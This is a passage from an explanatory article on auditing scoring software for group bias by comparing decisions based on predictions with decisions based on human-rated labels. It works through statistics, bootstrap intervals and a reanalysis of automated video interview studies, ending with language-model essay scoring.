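# Measuring bias by comparing decisions based on predictions with decisions based on the true labels

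## What is being compared, and why?

One way to measure bias in software that scores people is to compare decisions based on its predictions with decisions based on the true labels, which are the values its developers trained it to predict. The software gives each person a number, and a rule turns the numbers into decisions, such as which applicants get an interview, which households get aid, or which taxpayers get an audit. The rule often selects a larger share of one group than of another. To find out whether the software causes this difference, an evaluator can apply the same rule to the true labels and see whether the difference changes.

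*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) states the method in this form and applies it to job interviews. Psychometrics is the study of psychological measurement. Affective computing is computing that infers emotions and other mental qualities from behaviour. Related methods appear in the test-fairness theory of the 1970s and in research on aid targeting and tax audits.

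### From the construct to the decision

In an automated video interview, an applicant answers questions alone on camera, and software scores the recordings. The employer wants to find people who would be good to hire. This quality, hireability, is the construct, meaning what the decision should depend on, but nobody can measure it directly.

So the developers need a stand-in. Booth and colleagues had at least three trained raters score each applicant's hireability from videos, then averaged the scores. This average is the ground-truth label, the recorded value that a model learns to predict and that evaluators check its predictions against. Tay, Woo and colleagues explain in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that ground truth in machine learning means only the data that developers give a model to predict, with all the usual problems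 of reliability and validity.

Next comes the model. A program extracts features from each recording (the words, the loudness of the voice, the movements of the face), and the model learns from one set of applicants how the features go with the labels. It can then produce a prediction for an applicant whom no rater has seen, which is the point of building it. A prediction is still only a score. What settles the applicant's fate is the decision rule, the function that turns scores into decisions. Booth and colleagues used a top-k rule, which selects a fixed number of people with the highest scores, and set that number at 10% of all applicants. The whole chain runs:

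construct → ground-truth label → prediction → decision rule → decision

Error can enter well before the decision. Raters may mark applicants down for an accent that has no bearing on the job. The label may also capture a slightly different quality from the one shown in the video. Tay and colleagues point out that people manage the impression they make in a high-stakes interview, so a label based on reports by roommates or relatives would describe a somewhat different version of the applicant's personality. Any difference between the label and the construct, random or systematic, is label error. A different kind of error can arise between the label and the prediction if the software handles some people's recordings worse than others'. Booth and colleagues cite facial recognition, which tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people.

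What counts as a source of bias is partly a matter of definition. Booth and colleagues hold that a model that stays fixed after training cannot be a source, since it only maps the same features to the same score. On their view, the source must be the data, the feature extraction or the developers' choices. Tay and colleagues, five of the same six researchers, do count faulty training of the algorithm as a source. On either account, comparing outcomes detects bias in those outcomes, but finding its source takes further work.

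### Why unequal selection does not settle the matter

Suppose the top-10% rule selects 15% of the men who applied and 5% of the women. The gap may be due to bias, or the men in this pool may have been stronger applicants, in which case an accurate model would also select a larger share of them.

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). According to the 2014 edition, differences between groups should "trigger heightened scrutiny" for possible sources of bias, but they do not by themselves show that a test is biased or unfair. A joint committee is revising that edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee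 for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and AERA and NCME were still inviting their members' comments in 2026.

Booth and colleagues illustrate the position with height. A measure that finds men taller than women on average is not biased, and adjusting it to show equal heights would make it worse. NCME made a similar argument in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to a request that the University of California stop using admissions test scores. NCME wrote that criticising test results for reflecting inequalities in income and schooling is like blaming a thermometer for global warming.

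Both comparisons are persuasive because anyone can check the instruments. A tape measure shows who is taller, and a second thermometer can reveal that the first is faulty. There is no comparable instrument for hireability, and critics of the software dispute whether it measures hireability correctly. Under the position in the *Standards*, unequal outcomes alone therefore don't establish bias, but they could still be the result of bias. To investigate further, an evaluator needs evidence of how the groups differ that doesn't come from the model, and the labels are the closest thing available.

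### Bias and fairness

Psychometricians distinguish bias from fairness, though computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably. Booth and colleagues define bias as systematic error that affects groups differently, following the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). Software that scores every job applicant half a point too high is inaccurate but unbiased, because the error is the same for everyone. It would be biased if it scored only the women half a point too low.

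Such errors arise from contamination, when the score reflects something irrelevant to the construct, or from deficiency, when it leaves out something relevant. A model can have both problems. Booth and colleagues imagine a model that is trained only on White applicants and rates hireability from tone of voice and gesture. It would miss the ways other applicants show competence and score them on patterns that fit White applicants.

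Fairness is a value judgement about whether it is right to measure a quality in a certain way and use it for a certain purpose. Some people think jobs should go to all groups equally, and others think they should go by merit or by need. We cannot decide between these views by measuring anything. Absence of bias is one consideration among several in judging fairness. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of educational measurement, lists the views of fairness in the *Standards*: absence of measurement bias, equitable treatment during testing, valid use of each person's score, and access to whatever the test measures.

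Bias and unfairness do not always occur together. An accurate measure of height would be an unfair way to choose accountants. For the opposite case, Booth and colleagues cite an experiment by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who used real data to simulate college admissions. An algorithm with access to applicants' demographic data could help a college admit a larger share of Black students while meeting or exceeding its target for average grades. Many people would call that fairer, but Booth and colleagues class every algorithm of this kind as biased because, they argue, race is not part of the construct. Their own definition does not require this. If the same test score means different things in two groups, an algorithm that uses group membership may make less systematic error than one that does not.

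Tay and colleagues call a model biased if it magnifies or diminishes genuine differences between groups. Comparing decisions based on predictions with decisions based on the labels measures this bias, using the labels to represent the genuine differences. It does not address whether hireability, as these raters judged it, should decide who gets the job.

### The comparison itself

To evaluate bias at the decision stage, Booth and colleagues write, one examines group differences in the outcomes based on predictions and compares them with the outcomes of "applying the same decision function to the ground truth construct labels". They leave the choice of decision function open, but it must be the same in both cases.

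The prediction-based outcomes are the decisions applicants would receive if the employer relied on the software. The label-based outcomes are the hypothetical decisions the employer would reach by paying raters to watch every video, or by using a model that reproduced the raters' averages without error. Both cases use the same applicants and the same decision rule, so any change in the gap between groups must come from differences between the predictions and the labels.

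Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule selects the 20 highest scores from a pool of 100 men and 100 women. It selects 12 men and 8 women when applied to the labels, and 15 men and 5 women when applied to the predictions. The gap, defined as the men's selection rate minus the women's, is therefore 4 percentage points for the labels and 10 for the predictions. This method reports the difference between the two, an excess gap of 6 points. Someone who looked only at the software's decisions might attribute all 10 points to the software, although 4 of them were already in the raters' scores.

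Those 4 points may reflect a real difference in hireability, prejudice among the raters, or both, and the subtraction doesn't show which. Booth and colleagues therefore call it "absolutely essential" to take steps such as training the raters, choosing them from diverse backgrounds and monitoring how well they agree.

A cruder test would require equal selection rates for all groups. Booth and colleagues object that this presumes that the groups have equal distributions of the construct. The comparison uses the gap in label-based selection rates as its benchmark instead of a gap of zero. This choice is also an assumption, and how much better it is depends on the labels.

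The same reasoning applies to the scores themselves, before any decision rule is used. Booth and colleagues calculate the difference between men's and women's average scores in the labels, do the same for the predictions, and treat a discrepancy between the two differences as a sign of bias.

An unchanged gap between groups is weaker evidence that a model is unbiased than a changed gap is that it is biased. Tay and colleagues describe a model that favours one group at the upper end of the scale and the other at the lower end. The groups have equal average predictions, just as they had equal average labels, but almost everywhere on the scale, people with the same label get different predictions depending on their group. A rule that selects the top 10% would reveal this bias because it uses only one end of the scale, but a rule that selects the top half might not.

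### The basic statistics

The examples in this table use the same 200 applicants. For the last two rows, the 20 people with the highest labels count as those the rule should have selected.

| Statistic | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group that the rule selects | 15 of 100 men: 0.15 |
| Adverse impact ratio | The lower group selection rate divided by the higher one | 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 |
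| Cohen's d | The difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation within groups | Men average 4.6, women 4.4, pooled standard deviation 1.0: d = 0.2 |
| True positive rate | Among people whom the rule should have selected, the share it does select from the predictions | 9 of 12 men: 0.75; 4 of 8 women: 0.50 |
| False positive rate | Among people whom the rule should have passed over, the share it selects from the predictions | 6 of 88 men: 0.07; 1 of 92 women: 0.01 |

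An adverse impact ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. US guidelines treat values under 0.8 as a warning, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The rule applies to an employer's actual decisions, and Booth and colleagues stress that a selection system in the United States has to satisfy it whether or not anyone finds bias. In the invented pool, even decisions based on the labels have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67. An employer who replaced the software with the raters would remove the excess gap but still have a legal problem.

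Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the pooled variance. The pooled variance weights each group's variance by its size. For n₁ men with standard deviation s₁ and n₂ women with standard deviation s₂, it is ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2). By convention, a d between 0.2 and 0.5 is small to medium. If the women's average is subtracted from the men's, a positive d means that men score higher on average.

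Selection rates depend only on how many people the rule selects from each group, whereas true and false positive rates also depend on which people it selects. Suppose the predictions had led to the selection of 12 men and 8 women, just as the labels did, but none of these 8 women had been selected based on the labels. The excess gap and the true positive rate for women would both be zero.

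## How is the measure computed, step by step?

The calculation needs each person's group, true label and prediction, along with a decision rule to apply to both the labels and the predictions.

### The formula

Write t₁ and t₂ for the selection rates of groups 1 and 2 under the true labels, and p₁ and p₂ for their rates under the predictions. Then:

- label-based gap = t₁ − t₂
- prediction-based gap = p₁ − p₂
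- excess gap = (p₁ − p₂) − (t₁ − t₂)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the rule selects 300 of the 2,000. It selects 200 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2 when applied to the true labels, and 220 and 80 when applied to the predictions.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Predictions | 22% | 8% | 14 points | 0.36 |
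| Change | +2 points | −2 points | +4 points | −0.14 |

The excess gap is 4 percentage points. It also equals the change in group 1's rate minus the change in group 2's, as the bottom row shows.

In this example, 20 places have moved from group 2 to group 1. Moving 20 places would produce a larger excess gap if group 2 were smaller. If group 1 had 1,800 people and group 2 had 200, the move would raise group 1's rate by 1.1 points and lower group 2's by 10, for an excess gap of 11.1 points.

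Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use the same formula and call it "bias amplification". Their software scores science answers by eighth-grade students in California, and they compare how often English learners and other students get the top score. They also split the excess gap into two kinds of error. A group's rate of top scores from the software equals its rate under the labels, plus the share of its members who get the top score only from the software, minus the share who get it only under the labels.

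Suppose the software wrongly selects 60 people in group 1 and wrongly rejects 40, a net gain of 20. In group 2 it wrongly selects 20 and wrongly rejects 40, a net loss of 20. It wrongly rejects 4% of each group, so the whole excess gap comes from the additional wrongful selections in group 1. An evaluator who knows this can look for what inflates some scores in group 1, instead of what lowers scores in group 2.

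The documentation for Amazon's SageMaker Clarify defines the two gaps separately for yes/no labels. *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* defines the label-based gap, and *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* defines the prediction-based gap and explains how to compare the two. Clarify takes the label-based gap from the training data, so the two gaps may describe different people, and a difference between the samples could look like an effect of the model. Booth and colleagues avoid this by using the same people for both gaps.

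### Why both gaps must be reported

A positive excess gap does not always mean that a disparity widened. In each of these cases it is 4 points:

| Label-based gap | Prediction-based gap | Excess gap | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +14 | +4 | It widened |
| −10 | −6 | +4 | It narrowed |
| −2 | +2 | +4 | It switched direction and stayed the same size |
| 0 | +4 | +4 | It appeared where the labels had none |

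The sign shows only which group gained relative to the other. Under the AWS guidance, bias has increased whenever the prediction-based gap is larger than the label-based gap. That works if the label-based gap is positive, but in the second row the prediction-based gap of −6 is larger than the label-based gap of −10, even though the disparity shrank.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) solves this problem by checking which group the labels favour and setting the sign accordingly. A positive value then always means that the predictions favour the same group as the labels, but by a larger margin. A negative value can mean either that the predictions narrow the gap or that they reverse it. If the labels favour group 1 by 10 points, predictions that favour group 1 by 2 points give −8, and predictions that favour group 2 by 10 points give −20. A developer who minimised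 this number would therefore overcorrect. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, raises this objection to signed measures of amplification and minimises the absolute value instead.

Even a result of zero should be reported with the two gaps. As *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out, zero means that the predictions are as biased as the labels, which may be very biased.

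Reporting all four selection rates is better still. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) recommends giving each group's results because a gap can narrow when one group does worse and nobody does better. Selection rates cannot change this way if the number of places is fixed, but they can if everyone above a certain score gets a place.

### Same cutoff or same quota?

Applying "the same rule" to labels and predictions can mean using the same cutoff, such as "select everyone who scores above 6", or the same quota, such as "select the top 10%". These give the same answer only if labels and predictions have similar distributions, but predictions are usually less spread out than labels.

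In the study by Booth and colleagues, the labels ran from 1 to 7 and the predictions from about 3 to 6. Suppose an employer interviewed everyone who scored above 6. Some applicants would pass based on their labels, but none would pass based on their predictions. If the label-based pass rates favoured men by 5 percentage points, the prediction-based gap would be zero and the excess gap would be −5. The software would appear to have removed a disparity only because it rejected everyone. A 10% quota avoids this problem because it sets a lower cutoff for the predictions than for the labels.

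The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model classify people as employed or not from census records. They ran it once with precise arithmetic and once in a compressed format that companies use to save computing power. At the same cutoff, the compressed version selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.67 to 4.17 points. The audit's limit was 5 points, so the compressed version passed and the precise one failed. When Zhang and Chu made the compressed version select the same number of people as the precise one, it failed too.

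Wang and Russakovsky found a larger effect when they re-examined an earlier study of image recognition. The study's software classified 75.6% of the people in a set of photographs as men, but only 71.2% were labeled as men. When they moved the cutoff until the two shares matched, the study's measure of bias amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The study's own correction method reduced it only to 0.021.

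The evaluator should use the kind of rule that the organisation will use, whether a quota or a cutoff. An employer with ten interview slots has a quota, and so does an aid programme with a fixed budget. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, simulate such a programme by selecting the poorest 20% of regions, first according to household surveys and then according to predictions from satellite images. A licensing exam has a cutoff, its pass mark. With a cutoff, the excess gap combines a change in how many people pass with a change in who passes. Repeating the calculation with the number of passes held equal shows how much of the gap is due to each.

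Some rules look like quotas but are cutoffs. Zhang and Chu tested models that flag hospital patients at high risk of readmission. They set the cutoff at the score that separated the top 10% of patients in the training data, and they point out that the share of new patients above a fixed score can change.

### Ties in yes/no labels

Many labels have only two values, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a patient came back. A top-k rule needs a ranking, but these labels rank people into only two classes.

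In the example with 2,000 people, suppose that 200 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2 have the label "yes", and everyone else has "no". A rule that selects 300 people takes exactly those with a "yes". With only 200 places, the rule has to choose among 300 people with identical labels. If it chooses at random, the expected selection rates are 13.3% in group 1 and 6.7% in group 2, a gap of 6.7 points. With 400 places, 100 go to people labelled "no", and choosing them at random gives an expected gap of 9.4 points. The gap changes with the number of places even though the labels stay the same, and neither gap reflects any finer judgement about who deserves a place.

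The simplest solution is to set the number of places equal to the number of "yes" labels. Wang and Russakovsky choose a cutoff in a similar way. They estimate the share of positive labels from the training set, then classify that share of cases as positive, starting with the highest scores. If the real number of places is different, the evaluator should average over many random tie-breaks or give each tied person an equal fraction of the remaining places. Selecting tied people in file order is risky because the order may be related to group.

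Labels with more values can also produce ties. The average of three whole-number ratings on a seven-point scale has only 19 possible values, so in a pool of several hundred applicants, several may share the cutoff score.

Yes/no labels can also make the predictions look worse than they are. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. Its software predicts from gender alone, so it correctly gives every woman a probability of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone with a probability of at least one half, it hires all the men and none of the women. A quota of half the applicants would do the same. The gap between men and women grows from 2 percentage points to 100, and because the probabilities are accurate, the added 98 points come from turning them into decisions.

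### Results at every threshold

An excess gap is measured at one cutoff or quota, and a different one might give the opposite result. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 11 people. In one group, four people score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9. In the other group, all six people score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5. A cutoff of 0.45 selects 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. A cutoff of 0.6 still selects 20% of the first group but nobody from the second.

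Han and colleagues explain this with cumulative curves, which show the share of a group that scores below each value. At any cutoff, the gap in selection rates is the vertical distance between the two groups' curves. The gap is zero where the curves cross, and beyond that point the other group has the higher selection rate.

An evaluator can plot the label-based gap and the prediction-based gap as two lines on one chart. The horizontal axis should show the share of people selected rather than the raw score, since the same score may be common among labels and rare among predictions. Both gaps are zero when the rule selects nobody or everyone. The distance between the lines at each quota is the excess gap. Booth and colleagues tested only the top 10% and call for tests of other values.

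Such a chart can show that a result holds at most cutoffs. Wang and Russakovsky plotted bias amplification for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, and found it close to zero at almost every cutoff. On the same chart, the two racial groups they compared had very different false positive rates at all realistic cutoffs, so a chart of the excess gap can't replace charts of the error rates. Other measures can also move in opposite directions. In one test in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the cutoff brought the difference in false positive rates close to zero and the difference in false negative rates close to one.

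Han and colleagues also propose summarising all cutoffs in a single number, the area between the two cumulative curves. This area is zero only if the groups have the same distribution of scores. It is useful when nobody knows which cutoff an organisation will choose, but it includes cutoffs that no organisation would use and does not show which group benefits. If the number of places is known, the result at the cutoff that fills those places matters most. The evaluator should choose the cutoff before looking at the chart, to avoid picking the one with the most favourable result. Zhang and Chu fixed their main cutoffs before scoring any test records.

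### What the ratio hides

The adverse impact ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group each belongs to. Suppose the labels select 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, and the predictions select 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The ratio is 0.50 in both cases, so comparing the ratios would suggest the software had changed nothing. The excess gap, however, is −20 points.

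Booth and colleagues report a ratio of 0.70 for decisions based on predicted hireability. The ratio would be the same whichever sex had the advantage, so readers need the selection rates, 11% for women and 8% for men, to tell that the software favoured women.

Keeping the same group in the numerator solves the problem. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* defines the ratio this way, and in the example above it would rise from 0.5 to 2. Any ratio is still undefined if the rule selects nobody, because it becomes zero divided by zero. This doesn't settle whether ratios or differences are better for judging fairness, but readers can calculate both if the evaluator reports the four rates.

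### How sampling noise can look like disparity

Booth and colleagues' ratio of 0.70 depends on a small number of people. Their figures suggest that the software selected about 36 women and 15 men. If it had selected two more men and two fewer women, the ratio would have been about 0.83, and the software would have passed the four-fifths rule.

The count is exact if the evaluator only wants to know what happened to these applicants. To learn how the software would treat future applicants, the evaluator has to regard these ones as a sample, which can show a disparity by chance. For example, a lottery that picks 20 people from 100 men and 100 women favours neither men nor women, yet the adverse impact ratio averages 0.73 and is below 0.8 in about 48% of draws. This happens because the ratio can never be above 1, and any draw that picks unequal numbers of men and women lowers it.

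Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance differences also inflate many common summaries of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst group and the variance across groups. They derive that the measured variance exceeds the true variance, on average, by exactly the average sampling variance of the groups' results.

A signed gap doesn't have this problem at a fixed cutoff, because errors in the two directions cancel out on average, but an absolute gap does. Ceross and Zhu calculate an example in which two groups, of 500 and 2,000 people, have the same true rate of 50%, yet the absolute gap between their measured rates averages 2 percentage points.

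The excess gap should be calculated from signed gaps, because subtracting one absolute gap from another does not remove the error. In the same example, a second model has a true gap of 5 points, so the true difference between the models is 5. The measured difference averages only about 3, because noise inflates the smaller gap more than the larger one.

### The paired bootstrap

The label-based and prediction-based gaps come from the same people, so they tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The variance of the excess gap is the sum of the two gaps' variances minus twice their covariance. Leaving out the covariance treats the gaps as if they came from separate samples of people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two AI systems on the same tasks, where an unpaired analysis counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

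Each person scores +1 if only the predictions select them, −1 if only the labels do, and 0 otherwise. The average score in each group is the change in its selection rate when predictions replace labels. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the scores in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, the standard error of the excess gap is √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂).

With the errors described earlier (60 and 40 people in group 1, 20 and 40 in group 2), the paired analysis gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from −0.4 to 8.4, which, unlike the paired interval, includes zero.

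This formula treats the cutoffs as fixed. Under a quota they vary with the sample, and a bootstrap takes that into account. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) describes a paired version for comparing two systems, and Lum and colleagues describe how to resample within groups. Combined and applied to the excess gap, the procedure is:

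1. From each group, draw as many people as it contains, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Keep each person's label and prediction together.
2. Apply the decision rule to the labels and the predictions of the people drawn. For a quota, find both cutoffs again.
3. Calculate both gaps and the excess gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the excess gaps form the confidence interval.

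A person who appears several times has the same score each time, so the evaluator needs a rule for ties even if no two people in the original data have the same score. The evaluator should also count how many people in each group are selected by both the labels and the predictions, by the labels only, by the predictions only, and by neither. As Ceross and Zhu note, the cases where labels and predictions disagree are enough to calculate the change in a group's rate, but not the rates themselves.

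The interval applies to one finished model. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, drew 5,000 resamples for each result while keeping the model fixed, and states that its intervals leave out the effect of retraining. That effect can be large. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image model five times each, the models' accuracy ranking stayed the same, but their bias amplification varied too much to rank them. Judging a method of building models, and not just one model, requires training several models with it. Aiken and colleagues do this with 100 random divisions of their data into training and test regions. All 100 reuse the same surveys, however, so they do not show how much a new survey would change the result.

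With many groups, ordinary bootstrap intervals can miss the true value. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a model worked equally well, and calculated 95% intervals for the variance in performance across groups. None of the intervals in 1,000 simulations contained the true value of zero. The original sample already had chance differences between groups, and resampling added more. When the researchers subtracted both sources of noise, over 99% of the intervals contained zero. On real census data, the same correction removed the apparent evidence that a model's true positive rates differed by race and by age.

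Very small groups are a problem even when only two groups are compared. If the rule is a fixed cutoff and nobody in a group of eight reaches it on either the labels or the predictions, nobody from that group will reach it in any resample, and the bootstrap will show no uncertainty for that group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals for small groups are often too narrow and off-centre. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their dataset of science answers. For a typical question with about 200 answers from English learners, a test set would contain three or fewer that had earned the top score. They therefore measured the excess gap only on five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each.

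## What has it shown when software scores interviews and essays?

Booth and colleagues tried the comparison on their own interview data. Their software widened the gap between women and men on six of seven traits, but for hireability the change was only about four places. Later researchers have compared language models with human raters on far larger sets of essays, though most report only average scores or error rates.

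### The interview study

The researchers recruited 511 college students to do a mock interview for an invented job. Each student answered six questions alone on camera, with a few minutes to prepare each answer and one to three minutes to give it. One question was about a recent uncomfortable or difficult situation at work.

At least three trained raters scored each student on seven traits: agreeableness, openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness, extraversion, perceived intelligence and hireability. The averaged scores, which served as labels, had a reliability of 0.67, so about a third of their variance was noise from the raters.

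The software extracted about 7,900 features from each student's videos. Roughly 7,500 described words and phrases in an automatic transcript, 250 the face and body, and 125 the voice. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the labels from these features. The researchers left gender out of the features, but they note that vocal pitch and similar features reveal it anyway.

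With so many features and so few students, a model can memorise its training data. The researchers therefore used nested cross-validation. They divided the students into five parts and predicted the scores in each part with a model trained on the other four. To choose the model's settings, they repeated the procedure within those four parts, so no student's label influenced that student's own prediction. They then selected the top 10% by label and the top 10% by prediction. They excluded four non-binary students from the comparison because the group was too small.

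### Results for the seven traits

| Trait | Cohen's d, labels | Cohen's d, predictions | Adverse impact ratio, labels | Adverse impact ratio, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Openness | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
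| Perceived intelligence | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hireability | −0.11 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A negative d means that women scored higher on average. The raters gave women higher averages on six traits and men a higher average on emotional stability, and the predictions exaggerated all seven differences. Booth and colleagues suspect that the narrower range of the predictions explains part of the exaggeration, since d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation.

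The adverse impact ratio was lower when selection used predictions instead of the true labels, for every trait except perceived intelligence. Selection based on the labels met the four-fifths rule for three of the seven traits, but selection based on predictions met it for none.

The agreeableness figures mean little, because the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the labels. For the other traits the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.47. For hireability it was 0.43 among women and 0.44 among men, so the model ranked people about equally well within each sex, but it still selected women at a higher rate. A correlation calculated within each group can't reveal this kind of bias, because adding half a point to every woman's score would leave both correlations the same.

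### How many places changed hands?

The article gives no head counts, but we can reconstruct them from its rounded percentages and ratios. With 318 women, 189 men and 51 places, dividing the places between women and men in whole numbers reproduces all seven label ratios and four of the seven prediction ratios. For openness, the closest split gives a prediction ratio of 0.31 instead of the reported 0.32. The table below leaves out agreeableness, which the model could not predict, and emotional stability, where two splits fit the prediction ratio about equally well. Cohen's d gives the direction of each gap.

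| Trait | Selected by labels (reconstructed) | Selected by predictions (reconstructed) | Excess gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 33 women, 18 men | 43 women, 8 men | −8.4 points |
| Extraversion | 34 women, 17 men | 42 women, 9 men | −6.7 points |
| Conscientiousness | 42 women, 9 men | 47 women, 4 men | −4.2 points |
| Hireability | 32 women, 19 men | 36 women, 15 men | −3.4 points |
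| Perceived intelligence | 37 women, 14 men | 37 women, 14 men | 0 |

The ratios are a poor measure of how much changed. The ratio fell more for hireability, from 1.0 to 0.70, but only four places moved from men to women. For conscientiousness, the ratio fell from 0.36 to 0.14, and five places moved.

The four-place difference in hireability at the top 10% is compatible with software that favours neither sex. If the 51 places were drawn at random from the same 507 students, women would get 36 or more about one time in seven. But the excess gap compares the raters' list with the software's, so its uncertainty depends on how many people are on both. A 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if the lists shared more than 40 of their 51 names. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.43 implies about 15 shared names. Booth and colleagues give no interval, and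 calculating one with a paired bootstrap would require the individual records.

Openness is the only trait in the table where the change is larger than chance would usually produce, no matter how few names the lists share. The change is somewhat less surprising because it is the most extreme of several results.

The average scores are better evidence about hireability because they use all 507 students instead of only the top 51. Cohen's d differed by 0.26 between the raters' scores and the predictions, with a standard error of roughly 0.10. Relative to the spread of scores, the predictions probably favoured women more than the raters did. The study can't show how many interviews men would lose as a result if an employer invited only the top tenth.

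### Perceived intelligence: an unchanged disparity?

The ratio for perceived intelligence was 0.64 for both the labels and the predictions. In the reconstruction, 37 women and 14 men is the only division of the 51 places that gives 0.64, so women had the same advantage both times and the excess gap is zero.

That holds only for the top 10%. Across all students, the difference in average scores grew from 0.06 to 0.29 standard deviations in women's favour, so a different quota might well have produced an excess gap.

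The software also did not pick the same people as the raters. With a rank correlation of 0.40, only about 14 of the 51 students would be on both lists. The software could have replaced nearly three-quarters of the raters' choices without changing the ratio.

### A measure of bias, reported as a measure of fairness

Booth and colleagues propose the comparison as a way to evaluate bias, but in their case study they introduce the adverse impact ratio as a measure of fairness and use it to check whether the selection would comply with US civil rights law. They call the labels a baseline, but they never subtract the gap between groups in decisions based on the labels from the gap in decisions based on the predictions.

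The two uses can lead to different conclusions. Selection on predicted intelligence fails the four-fifths rule but has no excess gap. Selection on predicted conscientiousness fails the rule badly, with a ratio of 0.14, but so does selection on the raters' scores, with a ratio of 0.36.

### The companion study

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) removed the label-based gap between men and women before training any models. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and had at least three trained raters score each person's hireability. From the 465 women, they chose 262 whose labels closely matched those of the 262 men. Selecting the top 10% by label then selected women and men at the same rate (a ratio of 1.0), so any gap in the predictions was an excess gap.

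They trained separate models on words, voice, and face and body movement, and another on all three combined. They ran 100 trials for each model, dividing the same people into new training and test sets each time.

| Features | Rank correlation with labels | Average adverse impact ratio | Trials with a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 | 30% |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 | 28% |
| Face and body | 0.16 | 0.52 | 99% |
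| All combined | 0.46 | 0.76 | 73% |

Adding voice and video to the words hardly improved accuracy, and it lowered the ratio from 0.87 to 0.76. A ratio of 0.76 could easily arise by chance, though. A lottery for 52 places among 262 women and 262 men would produce an average ratio of about 0.82, and a ratio of 0.76 or lower in about 30% of draws. The models based on words or voice had higher ratios than the lottery's average. The face-and-body model's ratio of 0.52 is harder to attribute to chance, since a lottery would produce a ratio that low only about 1% of the time.

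Running 100 trials does not remove this uncertainty, because every trial used the same 524 people. Even so, the ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across trials. Booth and colleagues call the ratio highly sensitive and treat this standard deviation as a lower bound on how much the ratio would vary in other studies.

They also tried removing the features that best predicted gender. In the combined model, this raised the average ratio from 0.76 to 0.87 and lowered the rank correlation with the labels from 0.46 to 0.38. The original model's rank correlation was 0.09 higher for women than for men, and this difference disappeared. Adjusting the features separately within each sex raised the ratio only to 0.81 and did not remove the difference in accuracy. US law has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by group since 1991.

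Matching helps isolate what a model adds, but unmatched labels often differ between groups. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which describes a newer set of video interviews, tests whether observers' ratings vary with the applicant's background. Ratings of job-related competencies varied most consistently with education and gender, and little with ethnicity. An evaluator who used such ratings as the true labels would start with a gap between groups before a model made any predictions.

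### Language models with a decision rule

Essay scoring suits this method because testing organisations already have human scores and fixed cutoffs. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 human-scored essays. The model scored 12,100 other essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, including 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. Gayed sorted the model's scores into low, medium and high bands using the cutoffs the testing organisation had applied to its raters' scores. The model's band matched the raters' band for 78% of essays.

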